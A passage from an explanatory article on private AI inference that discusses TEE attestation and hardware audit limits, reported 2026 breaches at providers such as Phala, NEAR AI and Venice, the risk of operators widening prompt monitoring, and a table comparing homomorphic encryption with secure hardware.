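An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can also forge attestations, which would let an ordinary computer pass as a TEE. Apple tries to reduce the risk by photographing and X-raying circuit boards during manufacture and inspecting samples again later. It also routes requests so that an attacker who has compromised one machine cannot direct a chosen user's requests to it. Neither measure would stop Apple from attacking its own machines.

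Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit. Anyone can read open-source code, but hardly anyone outside the manufacturer can check whether a finished chip matches its design, and most designs are secret.

The known break-ins at private AI services in November 2026 exploited software. Miller (2026) examined several in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. Moore's canary experiment detected the theft of prompts from Phala, a provider that runs models only in TEEs. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area.

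At NEAR AI, another provider, the TEE was working, but the code inside it had a flaw. The software that ran the model accepted updates to the weights and could run the incoming data as code. NEAR AI had not set a password for this function. An attacker reached it through a second flaw and ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November. Attestation didn't help, because it shows which programs the machine loaded at the start, not whether they have flaws.

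Venice, which resells access to such models, sent the key for encrypting answers outside the encrypted part of the message, so someone who controlled Venice's servers could have replaced it with their own and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this. Miller found only one professional audit of the software that these smaller providers use.

These cases are weak evidence about how secure Apple's or OpenAI's systems are, since those companies have far more security staff. But they show that an audit has to check more than whether the attestation is valid.

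### Can the operator widen the checks later?

The main fear about client-side scanning, that the list of targets will grow, applies here too. If the classifier is a language model that follows written instructions, an operator could redirect it from biological weapons to political opinions by changing only the instructions.

If the monitoring instructions are part of the code that a TEE measures, changing them changes the hash in the attestation. The client can then withhold prompts from the new version until the user accepts it. Public logs can also record which code ran on which day, so an operator couldn't quietly add a check for a week and then remove it. A court or government could still order an operator to widen its monitoring, but the change would be hard to keep secret.

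This works only if somebody can understand what changed. Operators prefer to keep their classifiers secret because published ones are easier to evade. The hash of a secret classifier shows that it has changed but not what it now detects. ZDR-lite avoids this problem by making the model and the instructions available to both parties, but this also lets customers practise evading them. An operator could instead show the secret classifier to an independent auditor, whom users would then have to trust.

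Frequent updates make the auditor's job harder. teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, has reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software since July 2026. As early as August, teemoon noted that the update function had no password, but it missed the two flaws that made this dangerous.

Disclosure also doesn't let users block a change they dislike. A company that can choose between several operators can leave, but someone who depends on one service may have to accept the change.

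### The three approaches compared

The table assumes that the client holds its own key in the homomorphic systems and that the operator keeps the classifier inside the TEE.

| | Plain FHE | Hybrid HE | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the user must trust | Client software, lattice cryptography | The same, plus the symmetric cipher | Client software, chip makers, people with physical access, code in the TEE |
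| Speed | Bel-0 writes 1.7 tokens per second on eight GPUs | Same model speed, plus transciphering | About 5% slower than normal for 8 billion parameters, under 1% for 32 billion |
| Upload | About 0.5 MB per prompt, after 45 GB of keys | A few hundred bytes per prompt, after similar keys | About the size of the prompt |
| Models run so far | Language models with 8 billion parameters | Small networks, for example for heartbeats and images | 32 billion parameters in published timings, OpenAI's own models in tests |
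| What the operator can monitor | Account data and traffic; encrypted checks can refuse a prompt, but reporting it needs further steps | The same | Whatever the attested code releases, from one bit to whole conversations |

The approaches also differ in what a later break exposes. If someone breaks lattice cryptography in twenty years, they can read every homomorphic ciphertext that an operator has kept. A TEE creates new keys for each conversation and can delete them afterwards, so an attacker who later steals a chip's signing key can't use it to read old conversations. But they could impersonate the TEE and read new ones until clients stopped trusting that chip.
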